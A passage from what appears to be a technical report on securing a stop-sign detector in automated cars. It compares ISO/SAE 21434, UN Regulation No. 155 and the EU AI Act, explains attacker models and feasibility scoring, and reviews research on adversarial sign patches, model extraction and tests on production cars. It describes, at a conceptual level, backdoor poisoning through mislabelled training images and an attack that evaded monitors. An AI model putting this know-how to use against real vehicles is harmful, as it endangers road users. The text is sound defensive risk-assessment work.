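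| Threat scenario | Attack path | Feasibility | Risk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters camera images inside the car | Fit a device between the camera and the computer | Low | 3 | Have the computer check that images arrive unchanged |
| Someone replaces the model in an update | Steal the key that signs updates | Very low | 2 | Keep the key in protected hardware |
| Someone poisons the training images | Get a job at the labelling contractor | Low | 3 | Trace the images, check labels, test for known backdoors |
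| Someone puts a patch on a stop sign | Compute, print and attach the pattern | Medium | 4 | Compare detections with a map of stop signs |

All four threats end in the same collision, so their risk values differ only because of the feasibility ratings. If the team rated the patch's feasibility "low" instead of "medium", the patch's risk value would fall to 3, and the team might do less about it. The feasibility rating depends heavily on what the team assumes the attacker knows about the network.

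The risk values are also hard to connect with the recall target. Feasibility describes how easy an attack is, not how often people will try it, so a risk of 4 doesn't correspond to any number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. The recall target allows the car to miss 0.5% of the signs it encounters, but the TARA doesn't specify how much of that allowance to set aside for attacks.

For each risk, the team decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain it. The table shows only reductions. Since the map lacks temporary signs, the team might retain that part of the risk, but it would have to justify the decision in writing. A company can therefore follow the standard in full while selling a car that it knows a patch can fool.

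### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), as amended up to January 2025, requires two approvals. The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to handle risks from development until the last car of a type has left the road. The certificate is valid for at most three years. The manufacturer then applies for approval of each vehicle type, for which it must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test the protection. The approval authority examines the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle, concentrating on the high risks. ISO/SAE 21434 appears only in a footnote, as an example of what the authority's staff should know about.

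Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, and an authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer omits any of them. Three of the examples involve sensors: interference with them, their replacement by unauthorised hardware, and manipulation of the information they collect. The annex illustrates manipulation with a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. It also suggests comparing data from different sources as a possible defence against manipulated sensor data, much as the stop-sign car compares its camera data with a map.

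The regulation does not mention cameras, road signs, training data or machine learning. Its closest provision on manipulated surroundings is the magnet example. The list is a minimum, however, and manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk". In September 2022 the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles noted the conclusions of a workshop on the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022), the workshop concluded that the TARA requirements had made the main difference and that Annex 5 should not become a checklist. This advice matters for a car with a neural network because a manufacturer that only worked through the annex would never have to consider patches.

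The authority still has to judge whether a risk is relevant and whether the protection is proportionate. Before an authority grants its first approval, it must share its methods and minimum performance levels with the other authorities, which have 14 days to comment. If they disagree, the working party must agree on a common interpretation. This procedure could in principle settle how manufacturers should treat patches on signs, but only if someone raises the issue.

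### Four attacks at different distances from the car

The four threats in the TARA fit the two documents to different degrees.

| Attack | ISO/SAE 21434 | Regulation No. 155 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered camera data on the vehicle network | Inside | Inside |
| Tampered model update | Inside once it reaches the car; server out of scope | Inside, including the server |
| Poisoned training data at a supplier | At the edge | At the edge |
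| Patch on a road sign | At the edge | Outside the list of threats; inside the general duty if the risk is "relevant" |

There is no real dispute that the standards cover altered camera data. The images travel through one of the vehicle's electronic systems, and Annex 5 lists both malicious internal messages and hardware added to intercept traffic. The usual protection is for the receiving computer to verify where a message came from and whether anyone has changed it.

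The car can check an update's digital signature and reject a file that someone changed on the way. But if an attacker changes the network's weights before the supplier signs the file, the signature is valid and the car installs the tampered network. Annex 5 includes this possibility and also covers attacks on back-end servers, where the tampering is most likely to happen. ISO/SAE 21434 leaves those servers out of scope, so a manufacturer that relied on it alone could overlook them.

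An attacker who poisons the training data doesn't need access to the car or its updates. Somebody at the labelling contractor could, for example, add pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square and label them as advertising. The network may then learn to ignore signs with a yellow square while detecting all others normally. This is called a backdoor, and an ordinary recall test will not find it. The network could pass the test of 598 approaches without a failure, because none of those signs has a yellow square.

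The computers and images used to train a perception network are not part of the vehicle, although the network is. ISO/SAE 21434 requires the customer and the supplier to divide the security work between them, and requires evidence that tools do not harm cybersecurity. Whether this work includes the training set is open to interpretation. Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from suppliers, and its Annex 5 lists hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack". A network with a backdoor fits that description well, but the annex's mitigation is to follow best practice in development, which gives a data team very little guidance.

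Fernández Llorca (2025) led a review of autonomous vehicle testing for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with experts from universities and road-safety bodies. The review treats poisoning as a security threat and cautions that existing cybersecurity standards may not apply to AI. It recommends checking every production model for known backdoors, but notes that reliable detection is still an open research problem. The review found no reported case of poisoning in the field. Most of the attacks it lists worked only on models or datasets, and one disrupted lane detection on a small test vehicle.

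The patch on the sign causes the most disagreement. ISO/SAE 21434 is the obvious standard for deliberate manipulation, but a road sign is not an electronic system, and the attacker never touches the car. The standard's definitions can support either view. A threat scenario involves damage to a property of an asset, such as its integrity. The patch damages the integrity of the list of detected signs, because a sign is missing from it, but not that of the camera image, which shows the patched sign accurately and arrives unchanged. A team that lists only the images as assets can therefore leave the patch out of its TARA without breaking any rule.

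The standard's definition of a weakness as a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour" supports including stickers placed on road signs to mislead the car, because a weakness doesn't have to be a mistake. That suits neural networks, whose susceptibility to manipulated inputs, as Fernández Llorca explains, is inherent in how they work and not a bug. The magnet example in Annex 5 also supports including the stickers, since a person holding a magnet changes what a sensor measures without breaking into any electronics. But the magnet has to be next to the gearbox, while the sign stands on a public street. For such tampering, the annex lists preventing and detecting unauthorised access as the mitigation, but putting a sticker on a sign requires no access to the car. The manufacturer would have to find another mitigation, as the regulation requires whenever the listed one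 doesn't fit.

According to the review, many AI engineers see manipulated inputs as more of a performance issue than a security problem, and conventional security flaws seem to be more common in practice. This view has some merit, because a sticker from a football fan, who is not an attacker, may hide the same part of a sign as a computed patch. Under ISO 21448, the fan's sticker is a triggering condition, like low sun. But a manufacturer can estimate how often fans put stickers on signs, whereas an attacker chooses the pattern and the junction. The review counts such attacks as security threats. It lists one on traffic signs that researchers had demonstrated on a vehicle or a similar testbed, but it attributes the known failures of vision systems in real traffic to ordinary causes.

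If the security team regards the patch as a performance problem and the AI team regards it as a security problem, neither will test for it. The manufacturer could prevent this by naming the patch in its agreement with the supplier on how to divide the security work.

### Levels of rigour and targets for attack feasibility

A further document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, is meant to help companies decide how much security work to do and what to demand from suppliers. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected it to appear in the first quarter of 2026. But the German standards body's catalogue entry, *Road vehicles* (DIN, 2026), lists it as a new draft dated July 2026, and no published edition seems to have appeared since.

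The draft PAS 8475 develops the cybersecurity assurance level (CAL), which ISO/SAE 21434 introduced in an annex. *Overview of PAS 8475* (Lightman, 2025) describes three levels, named basic, intermediate and advanced. A higher level can mean additional activities, more depth, more formal methods or more independent reviewers. According to *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025), engineers assign a level to each cybersecurity goal based on the threat's impact and its attack vector, which is how the attacker reaches the target, for instance over a network or by physical access. All requirements derived from the goal inherit its level, and each part of the vehicle must meet the highest level among its requirements.

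In the example, one goal could be to prevent anyone from installing a manipulated model. The possible impact is severe and the attack could come over the internet, so the goal and the computer that runs the network would probably both get the advanced level. Wooderson proposes that at this level the assessor should be independent of the department that did the work, including its management and budget. The patch is harder to classify because attack vectors describe ways into a system, and the attacker needs physical access to the sign but not to the car.

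Even at the advanced level, a CAL measures how thoroughly people worked, not how well the system resists attack. The draft's examples of verification include penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attackers, and fuzz testing, in which they feed a program large amounts of malformed data. A team could carefully run both on the interfaces of the perception computer without ever testing the camera on a sign with an adversarial patch.

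Targeted attack feasibility (TAF) comes closer to a requirement on the product. It limits how feasible an attack may be after the supplier adds its protections. In Lightman's example, a carmaker orders a component that will sit behind a secure gateway and specifies TAF 1 for its communication path. The supplier must reduce the feasibility of attacks on that path to "medium". It can choose how, and the carmaker doesn't have to reveal the vehicle's design.

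A carmaker could demand that the feasibility of the patch attack fall from "medium" to "low". The supplier might achieve this by keeping the network secret, so that experts would need several months to compute a good patch. Once computed, though, the patch may still hide the sign in every frame. A second supplier might train a network that still finds the sign in 80% of frames under attack, although anyone could print the patch in an afternoon. The first supplier would get the better feasibility rating even though the second supplier's network had higher recall under attack. TAF is also only a target and will probably appear in an informative annex, so companies would be free to ignore it.

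Wooderson also asks whether CALs could usefully be linked to independent security evaluation, in which an accredited laboratory examines the product itself. Smartcards and digital tachographs already go through such evaluations, but critics find the process slow, expensive and difficult to extend to the many different systems in a car. His overview names existing evaluation profiles for processors and secure memories but has only question marks for the rest of the supply chain. A carmaker that wants an independent judgement on how well a detector resists patches will therefore have to agree on the method with the laboratory.

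### Where the EU AI Act and the UN stand

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the attacks missing from Annex 5. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model err. However, the article does not apply directly to cars, because the EU's vehicle type-approval laws are listed in Section B of Annex I of the Act, and only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products under those laws.

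The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised these provisions in July 2026. The provisions that now apply are the rule for classifying systems as high-risk, a new article on testing in real-world conditions, and a group of articles that mostly amend other laws. According to the regulation's preamble, sector-specific laws will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". For machinery, which the regulation moved into Section B, the Commission must adopt such requirements in time for 2 August 2028. The regulation sets no comparable deadline for cars.

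The Act's rules for high-risk AI in regulated products also take effect on that date, according to the October 2026 version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By then, only one of the European standards meant to explain the rules had appeared, and it concerns quality management. A supplier can already use Article 15 as a guide to what vehicle law may one day require, but there is no European standard yet for testing a detector against that article.

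The stop-sign detector would very probably count as high-risk. Fernández Llorca had pointed out that definitions of "safety component" from other industries fit autonomous vehicles badly, because they cover only parts that a product can work without, and a driverless car needs its perception to drive. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a new paragraph that removes most of the doubt by treating an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

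Since 2020, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles has discussed how AI affects vehicle rules. In October 2026, Japan proposed working out requirements for end-to-end systems, which suggests that the discussion is still at an early stage.

### What compliance gives a recall claim

The cybersecurity work supports the claim that the detector finds stop signs in 95% of frames by helping to ensure that the test result still applies on the road. If the car accepts only signed files and the supplier protects its build server, we have good reason to believe that the car runs the network that passed the test. Protecting the camera connection gives reason to believe that the network receives what the camera recorded, and protecting the settings keeps the threshold at 0.5. Without these protections, someone could tamper with every car in the fleet overnight, and the test result would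 no longer apply to them.

None of this helps establish the 95%. A detector that finds only 60% of signs could receive the same certificate and type approval under Regulation No. 155, as long as nobody can tamper with it. The approval also does not establish what happens when someone puts a patch on a sign. The authentic camera then sends an unaltered image to the original network, which may still miss the sign. To find out how often it does, the team has to decide which attacker the detector should withstand and test it against that attacker's patches.

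## Choosing the attacker and the access the attacker has

Recall under attack depends on who designed the attack. Suppose the stop-sign detector finds a patched sign in 85% of frames if the patch's designer worked only with networks from the internet, but in 20% if the designer had a copy of the car's own network (both figures are invented). A team could report either figure in its safety case as "recall under attack". To make the figure meaningful, the team needs an attacker model, which is a written statement of the attacker's goal, position, knowledge, resources and opportunity.

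### Goal, place and means

Chakraborty and Chen's report for the University of California, *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), distinguishes three attacker goals: hiding an object, creating one that isn't there, and making the system misclassify one. For the stop-sign detector, misclassifying a sign is equivalent to hiding it, because a stop sign labelled as a speed limit counts as a miss. A team should add a fourth goal, shifting an object's position, because if the component places the sign a few metres to the side, the car may assign it to another road and drive on. Hiding signs lowers recall, creating them breaks Hawkins's 1% limit on false detections, and shifting them breaks his limit of 1.2 metres.

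The goal also has to specify how much the attacker must achieve. Hiding the sign in one frame changes nothing, because the car has about 30 usable frames on each approach. The attacker has to suppress detections until the car has passed the point where it should brake.

An attack can start in the road scene, at the sensor, on the vehicle's internal network, or in the chain that produces and updates the model. In *SoK*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) rated 38 published attacks on the camera and the software behind it. Of these, 32 start in the physical world, but 18 of the 32 take effect only inside the camera or in later processing, so a team that considers only what a sign looks like to a person would miss them. Some of the 18 use controlled light to exploit the way many cameras read out an image line by line.

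Teams also overlook points of attack inside the car. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* that a threat analysis of the whole vehicle assumes attackers cannot reach internal elements directly, while an analysis of a single function does not. In *Threat Modeling for Autonomous Driving*, Ma, a security engineer at the self-driving truck company PlusAI, gives the example of an internal messaging interface without authentication. Any program on the car's computer could use it to send false messages to perception and planning. The analysts missed the interface because they had worked from architecture diagrams. In the stop-sign car, an attacker with this access could delete the sign from the list of detected objects without altering the image or the network.

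For the patch on the stop sign, a short attacker model could look like this.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the car from detecting one chosen stop sign in time to brake |
| Place | The surface of the sign; no contact with the car |
| Knowledge | The general type of network and public images of stop signs, but not the car's own network |
| Resources | One machine-learning expert, a month of work, an ordinary computer and printer |
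| Opportunity | A few minutes at the sign at night; the patch then stays until somebody removes it |

The last entry distinguishes a patch from a projected image. A patch affects every car that passes, even after the attacker leaves, whereas a projected image lasts only while someone keeps a projector running near the sign.

### What the attacker can see of the network

With white-box access, the attacker knows the network's structure and all its weights. The attacker can calculate how each change to an image would change the confidence score, and can refine an attack on a private computer before trying it on a road. An engineer at the supplier may already have the weights file. A supplier may also act under pressure from a government or army, which an EU risk assessment, NISCG (2026), lists among the top risks for connected and automated vehicles. If the supplier sells the same network to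 several carmakers, a leak from one exposes them all. If a carmaker builds on an open-source driving system, such as Apollo, part of its perception software is public from the start.

An attacker can also buy a car, or just its computer from a scrapyard, and try to extract the software. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, examined ten published attacks on automotive components. Seven used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four included an attack on a cryptographic computation. In one case they cite, researchers disturbed the power supply to bypass a protection and had a complete copy of the software after about three days. Equipment for this kind of attack starts at tens of dollars. The published attacks they describe targeted systems such as keyless entry, engine immobilisers and control units, so they show that attackers can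 extract software from a car, but not how hard it would be to extract a perception network.

With query-based black-box access, the attacker can't see inside the network but can submit images, observe the output and adjust the next image. This is plausible if the car shows its detections on the dashboard, or if the owner can connect the car's computer on a workbench and feed it images. It is much less plausible if the attacker has to infer each result from whether a passing car brakes, because each attempt then requires a car to drive up to a sign. Checking that images come from the car's camera, which the supplier may do anyway to prevent tampering, makes queries on a workbench harder.

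With surrogate-based black-box access, the attacker develops the patch on a surrogate, a network similar to the car's, without seeing or querying the car's own network. The attacker relies on the patch causing the same mistake in both networks, which researchers call transferability. Public datasets of road signs and public base models make this access easy to get. Base models are pretrained networks that developers download and retrain for their own task, and if the supplier started from a public one, the attacker can start from the same one. Nobody can prevent this kind of access, so the open question is how well the patch works on the real car.

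Researchers also call attackers "grey-box" if they have partial knowledge, for example if they know the network's structure but not its weights. The term covers so many cases that an attacker model should list what the attacker knows.

### Five factors and their points

ISO/SAE 21434 lets companies choose how to rate an attack's feasibility. The most detailed of the three methods in its annex adds up points for five factors, and more points mean a more difficult attack. Breier and Hou reproduce the example values as follows.

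| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to a month 4; up to six months 17; longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

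A sum of up to 13 gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Elapsed time includes the time spent finding the weakness, developing the attack and applying it.

The knowledge factor measures how closely the company guards the information the attacker needs, which is different from whether the attacker has white-box or black-box access. White-box access to an open-source network needs only public knowledge and scores 0, whereas an attack that needs even one secret design document can score 7 or 11.

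In the threat analysis for the stop-sign car, the patch had medium feasibility. The next table uses illustrative points to show one way to arrive at that rating, and what happens if only the knowledge factor changes.

| Factor | Attacker needs confidential details of the network | Public information is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time: up to a month | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise: expert | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | 7 | 0 |
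| Window of opportunity: easy | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment: standard | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 18 | 11 |
| Feasibility | Medium | High |
| Risk value for a severe impact | 4 | 5 |

The car, the sign and the patch are identical in both columns. Moving from confidential to public removes 7 points, but the medium band is 6 points wide and the low band is 5. The rating therefore changes whenever the other four factors total 7 to 24.

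An attacker who extracts the network from a bought car needs specialised equipment but no confidential documents. If the work still takes no more than a month, the sum is 15 and the feasibility is medium. When several routes lead to the same harm, the standard gives the example of using the highest rating. A single route based on public information therefore makes the patch's feasibility high, even if the supplier keeps its files confidential.

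Elapsed time can shift the result even more. If designing the patch takes five weeks instead of four, the points for elapsed time rise from 4 to 17. The attack that needs confidential details then scores 31 instead of 18, and its feasibility drops from medium to very low. Nobody can estimate such work to within a week. Breier and Hou cite industry experts who found that the method gives inconsistent results. They also cite an earlier study of machine-learning models in automated driving, which concluded that a single value cannot express the attacker's effort.

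The other two methods in the annex avoid these estimates but are of little use for patches. One uses only the attacker's route to the target and gives any attack that needs physical access a very low feasibility rating. The other multiplies 8.22 by four metrics from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scale for rating software flaws. Physical access sets one metric to 0.20, so the product cannot exceed 0.91, and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. If a team classes the patch as a physical attack because somebody has to touch the sign, both methods give it a risk value of 2, even if a working pattern is available online.

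### A lane-keeping attack with and without design data

*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) shows how much a rating can depend on the knowledge the attacker is assumed to have. The paper simulates an attack on a lane-keeping function that falsifies one measurement on the vehicle's internal network. One version of the attacker has confidential design data about the vehicle and its monitoring software, while the other has only recordings of normal driving.

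Both versions pushed the car about 1.25 metres off its intended path, enough to leave the lane, and kept it outside for about nine seconds. None of the seven monitors raised an alarm on more than 2.4% of the samples during either attack, compared with 1% in normal driving.

| Factor | With design data | With recordings only |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | 7 | 0 |
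| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 21 | 8 |
| Feasibility | Low | High |

If the attacker doesn't need design data, the attack scores 13 points lower and the risk value rises from 3 to 5. The knowledge factor accounts for 7 of those points, which alone would have raised the feasibility only to medium. The other 6 come from time and expertise, because an attacker who doesn't need design data also doesn't need an expert to work with it. A team that changes the knowledge factor should therefore check the other factors too.

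The attack shows that a low rating based on secrecy can be wrong from the start if nobody has looked for a method that works without the secret. Because the attack bypassed the camera, it doesn't establish that anyone could design a good patch without the car's network. The researchers assigned the points using their own judgement.

ud din and Ahmed also point out that none of the five factors reflects whether the car would notice the attack. Crude attacks that set off the monitors immediately got the same maximum risk value as the one that evaded them. They propose reducing the risk value by the share of the attack that the best monitor detects. For the patch, this would give the team credit for comparing detections with a map of stop signs, but only if it had measured how often the comparison works.

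### Why published rankings disagree

A team that uses a published ranking of attacks instead of assigning the points itself has to choose which ranking to use, because Chakraborty and Chen's is nearly the reverse of the one from Munich.

Chakraborty and Chen surveyed 56 papers on physical attacks and estimated how likely someone is to use each type in daily life. They gave each type a value of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for how easy it is to deploy, how well it escapes notice and how cheap it is, then multiplied the three values. A patch is easy to deploy (1), somewhat conspicuous (2/3) and cheap (1), so it scores 0.67. A projected image gets 1/3 on all three criteria, so it scores 0.04.

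Kühr and colleagues adapted the points method of ISO/SAE 21434. They left out elapsed time, replaced the window of opportunity with the distance at which researchers had tested the attack, and gave 11 points for white-box, 5 for grey-box and 0 for black-box knowledge. They then combined feasibility with impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5.

| Type of attack | California: likelihood score, 0 to 1 | Munich: risk value, 1 to 5 |
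|---|---|---|
| Printed image or patch | 0.67 to 1 | 2 to 3 |
| Specially shaped object | 0.33 | 1 to 2 |
| Projected image or light pattern | 0.04 | 3 to 5 |
| Laser or other directed light | 0.04 | 1 to 5 |
| Sound aimed at the camera | 0.04 | 1 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the knowledge factor. One sticker attack has a risk value of only 2 in the Munich study, and 11 of its points are for white-box knowledge. Without those points, it would have at most 12, even if it needed several experts, so its feasibility would be high and its risk value 4. Chakraborty and Chen define the attacker's knowledge as one of seven metrics but do not yet score it.

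Knowledge is only part of the explanation. If we add it to the Californian score as a fourth value and give white-box patches the lowest possible rating of 1/3, a patch still scores 0.22, well above the projection's 0.04. The other reason is that the Munich study hardly penalises conspicuous equipment. Chakraborty and Chen describe a laser set-up that would cost roughly $10,000, is awkward to transport and would attract passers-by's attention. The ISO/SAE 21434 scale counts only 4 points against an attacker for specialised equipment, and none for being seen.

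The Californian ranking seems more useful for stop signs, since a person with a grudge is more likely to put up a sticker than to operate a laser at a junction. But Chakraborty and Chen acknowledge that its values are subjective and say that real ones would require a user study. The Munich study's low values for stickers are based on a handful of papers, because it deliberately excludes general research on physical adversarial attacks, which includes much of the work on patches.

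In *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, Grosse and Alahi (2024) reviewed over 170 papers and assessed attacks by exposure and severity. Besides attacks through the road scene, they cover backdoors, privacy breaches and the copying of models. They call for more realistic security evaluations and more research on transferability, attacks during training and whole systems. These gaps are a reason to be careful with the other two rankings, which take their information about attacks from research papers.

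Training-time attacks in particular get very different ratings. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) rate the feasibility of poisoning the training data as high and that of a deceptive sticker on a vehicle as medium, based on their own judgement. The team that wrote the threat analysis for the stop-sign car rated poisoning as low. The ratings differ because Pavlitska and colleagues assume that someone uploads manipulated images to a dataset, whereas the stop-sign team assumed that the attacker would first have to get a job at the labelling contractor. If the supplier also collects images from the internet, the stop-sign team should change its rating.

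### Does secrecy count as protection?

Secrecy earns credit under the points table, since an attack that needs strictly confidential information gets 11 points before anyone has tested the network. This has some justification. Brighente and Conti (2024) argue that the most prevalent attacks on AI rely on unrealistic assumptions, such as access to the model's parameters. Publishing an attack doesn't necessarily make it usable either. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz use an attack on traffic-sign recognition to argue that feasibility also depends on whether someone can reproduce the attack from the published description or code, and whether it works in a real environment. Research code is often immature or poorly documented, so an attacker may need considerable skill to get it running.

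Breier and Hou, by contrast, do not count obscurity as resistance. They rate knowledge as public unless there is evidence that the attacker needs controlled information and cannot recover it from another unit of the same type. Knowledge of a perception network would often be rated public under this rule, because every car of the same model carries the same file. An attacker can study a car's computer from a scrapyard for as long as necessary, then use the result against any car in the fleet.

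They also rate attacks for followers who repeat a known procedure, because cars can stay on the road for well over a decade. In one example, an attacker uses electromagnetic pulses to get past a check on the car's software. The first attacker needs months to find the right settings, so the attack scores 27 points and its feasibility is very low. For a follower with the published procedure and a unit of their own, the same attack on the same car scores only 11 points, so feasibility is high. A patch is even easier to repeat, because once a working pattern is public, a layman can print it in a day with standard equipment, and the attack scores a single point for the window of opportunity.

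Breier and Hou's position suits a safety case better because the claim has to hold for as long as the cars are in use. Secrecy can still delay the first attack, which gives the supplier time to improve the network, but the supplier would have to support two separate claims to count secrecy as protection.

The first is that nobody can extract the network from a car. A successful extraction would affect the whole fleet and could contribute to a fatal crash, so under Breier and Hou's scheme only test results on hardware representative of the production car would earn points, not a description of the protective measures.

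The second claim is that patches designed on surrogate networks don't work on the car. If they do work, extraction hardly matters. Breier and Hou say that one attack path dominates another if it can cause at least the same harm and needs no more of any of the five factors. If a surrogate patch hides the sign and takes no more effort than a patch based on the extracted network, better protection of the car's memory will not reduce the risk from patches, though it may still be worthwhile to protect the supplier's investment.

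The team can test for both situations by writing two attacker models for the patch. The first attacker has the car's exact network, a role the supplier's own testers can play because they have the weights. The second has only a stated set of public networks and datasets. If cars in the field reveal their detections to the owner, the team also needs a third attacker who can make a stated number of queries. If recall were 20% against the first attacker and 85% against the second, secrecy would account for 65 percentage points of recall, which the car could lose as soon as somebody published the network.

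## Measuring and stating recall under attack

A recall of 20% against a patch would hardly show in an average over all driving. Suppose the stop-sign detector finds 99% of ordinary signs and 20% of signs with a patch on them, and one in 10,000 signs that the car meets carries a patch (all three figures are illustrative). Average recall is then

0.9999 × 0.99 + 0.0001 × 0.20 = 0.9899.

The car misses a patched sign 80% of the time, but average recall has dropped by less than 0.01 percentage points. Even if the patch hid the sign every time, average recall would still round to 98.99%.

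The average also means little for a particular car. A car whose daily route passes the patched junction meets a patched sign every day, however rare such signs are nationally.

A safety case needs a separate claim about recall under attack, which is the probability that the component detects a sign given that a specified type of attacker has altered it. The claim does not require an estimate of how often such attacks occur, but it is meaningless without a definition of the attacker.

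### Thirty tests on four production cars

Most published figures on such attacks come from research networks. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference, tested four car models sold to the public. They were from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the United States, and they recognise signs and display them to the driver. One model recognises stop signs, two recognise speed limits and one recognises both, for a total of five functions.

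The researchers used three published methods of hiding a sign with a printed pattern. They applied each method to two public surrogate networks, without access to the cars' own software. This gave six patterns for each of five functions, and they drove each of the 30 combinations three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded on every drive in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for unfamiliar networks.

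| Car and sign | Patterns that hid the sign | Does the car remember signs? |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The published rates were a poor guide to which attack would work. The method with the highest rate, 89.8%, hid nothing, while one of the two successful patterns came from the method with the lowest, 18.9%. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because none of the original teams had released code. Errors in rebuilding them are unlikely to explain the failures, since the rebuilt versions performed about as well as the originals or better on the networks from the original papers.

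However, with only three drives per combination, an attack that failed every time could still work on up to 63% of approaches, at 95% confidence. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every car from five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

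### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory until they pass it. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still treated the sign as present. An ordinary tracker would have dropped it after about three seconds.

With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while one who wants the car to see a false sign has to succeed only once. Suppose there are 20 such moments, they are independent, and either attack works at each with a probability of 0.9. The real sign then stays hidden with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, while a false sign is practically certain to register. Even if the false sign worked with a probability of only 0.1 at each moment,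 it would register on 88% of approaches.

The moments are not really independent, for the same reason that misses in neighbouring frames come in runs. If they were fully dependent, the attack would hide the sign on 90% of approaches. The 12% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the best case for the car, and a team can't use it without data on how long the attack's effect lasts.

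Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into a measure that divides the approach into stretches and multiplies their success rates. Against networks that the attacker knew completely, the three methods hid the sign in 57%, 87% and 48% of frames on average. Under the new measure, their rates were 7%, 45% and 5%. The second method can also produce false signs, for which the corresponding rate was 88%. The measure treats the stretches as independent, so the low figures for hiding may be too low.

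Memory also does not explain the results for the individual cars, since Car 1 resisted every pattern without such memory and Car 2 missed the stop sign despite having it. The test speed may also have affected the results. The researchers drove at 5 mph, the limit on their rooftop car park, and a car at that speed takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. At 30 mph it takes less than four seconds, so the cars had about six times as many chances to detect the sign as they would have on a road at that speed.

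Adding a memory to the stop-sign car would make patches that hide signs less dangerous but printed false signs more dangerous, because the car would remember a single false detection until it reached the supposed sign.

### From the component to the car

A test of the component alone can overstate the risk from the vehicle. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) put a patched stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it. With an undefended detector, the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres, but it hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all frames between 8 and 4. The stop-sign car needs 39 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so a patch that works only within 12 metres takes effect too late to keep the car from braking in time, provided that the car retains the detection once it has begun to brake. A recall figure averaged over the last 20 metres would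 greatly overstate the danger of this patch. With a sharper camera, the patch might work from further away.

Simulations can also overstate the risk by giving an attack more computing time than it would have on the road. Huang, Ellis and Belguith (2025), in *Multi-Scenario Simulation of Machine Learning Based Vision Attacks in CARLA*, altered a simulated car's camera images while it drove. Collision rates rose from 12% to over 60% in town and from 3% to over 95% on motorways. But even the fastest of these attacks would have to run 60 times faster to keep up with a real camera. An attacker who computes a patch in advance does not face this limit.

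None of this shows that a particular vehicle is safe. The 6.67% is an average over five functions, and Car 2 missed the stop sign on every drive with two of the patterns. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, an undefended car travelling at 40 km/h missed more than half of the patched signs in one setting, even though it needed only three detections to start braking.

Results for one network are also a poor guide to another. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, moved a camera towards printed stop signs with computed patterns on them. The attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the network. One conspicuous pattern never succeeded against a design trained on American signs, but always succeeded against the same design trained on German ones. They counted an attack as successful only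 if the network reported the specific wrong sign the attacker had chosen, so a rate of 0% does not mean that the network recognised the stop sign. In their digital tests, the traffic-sign networks that researchers usually attack were also much more vulnerable than general-purpose ones. The team making the safety case therefore has to test its own network, trained on its own data, in its own car.

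### What defences cost

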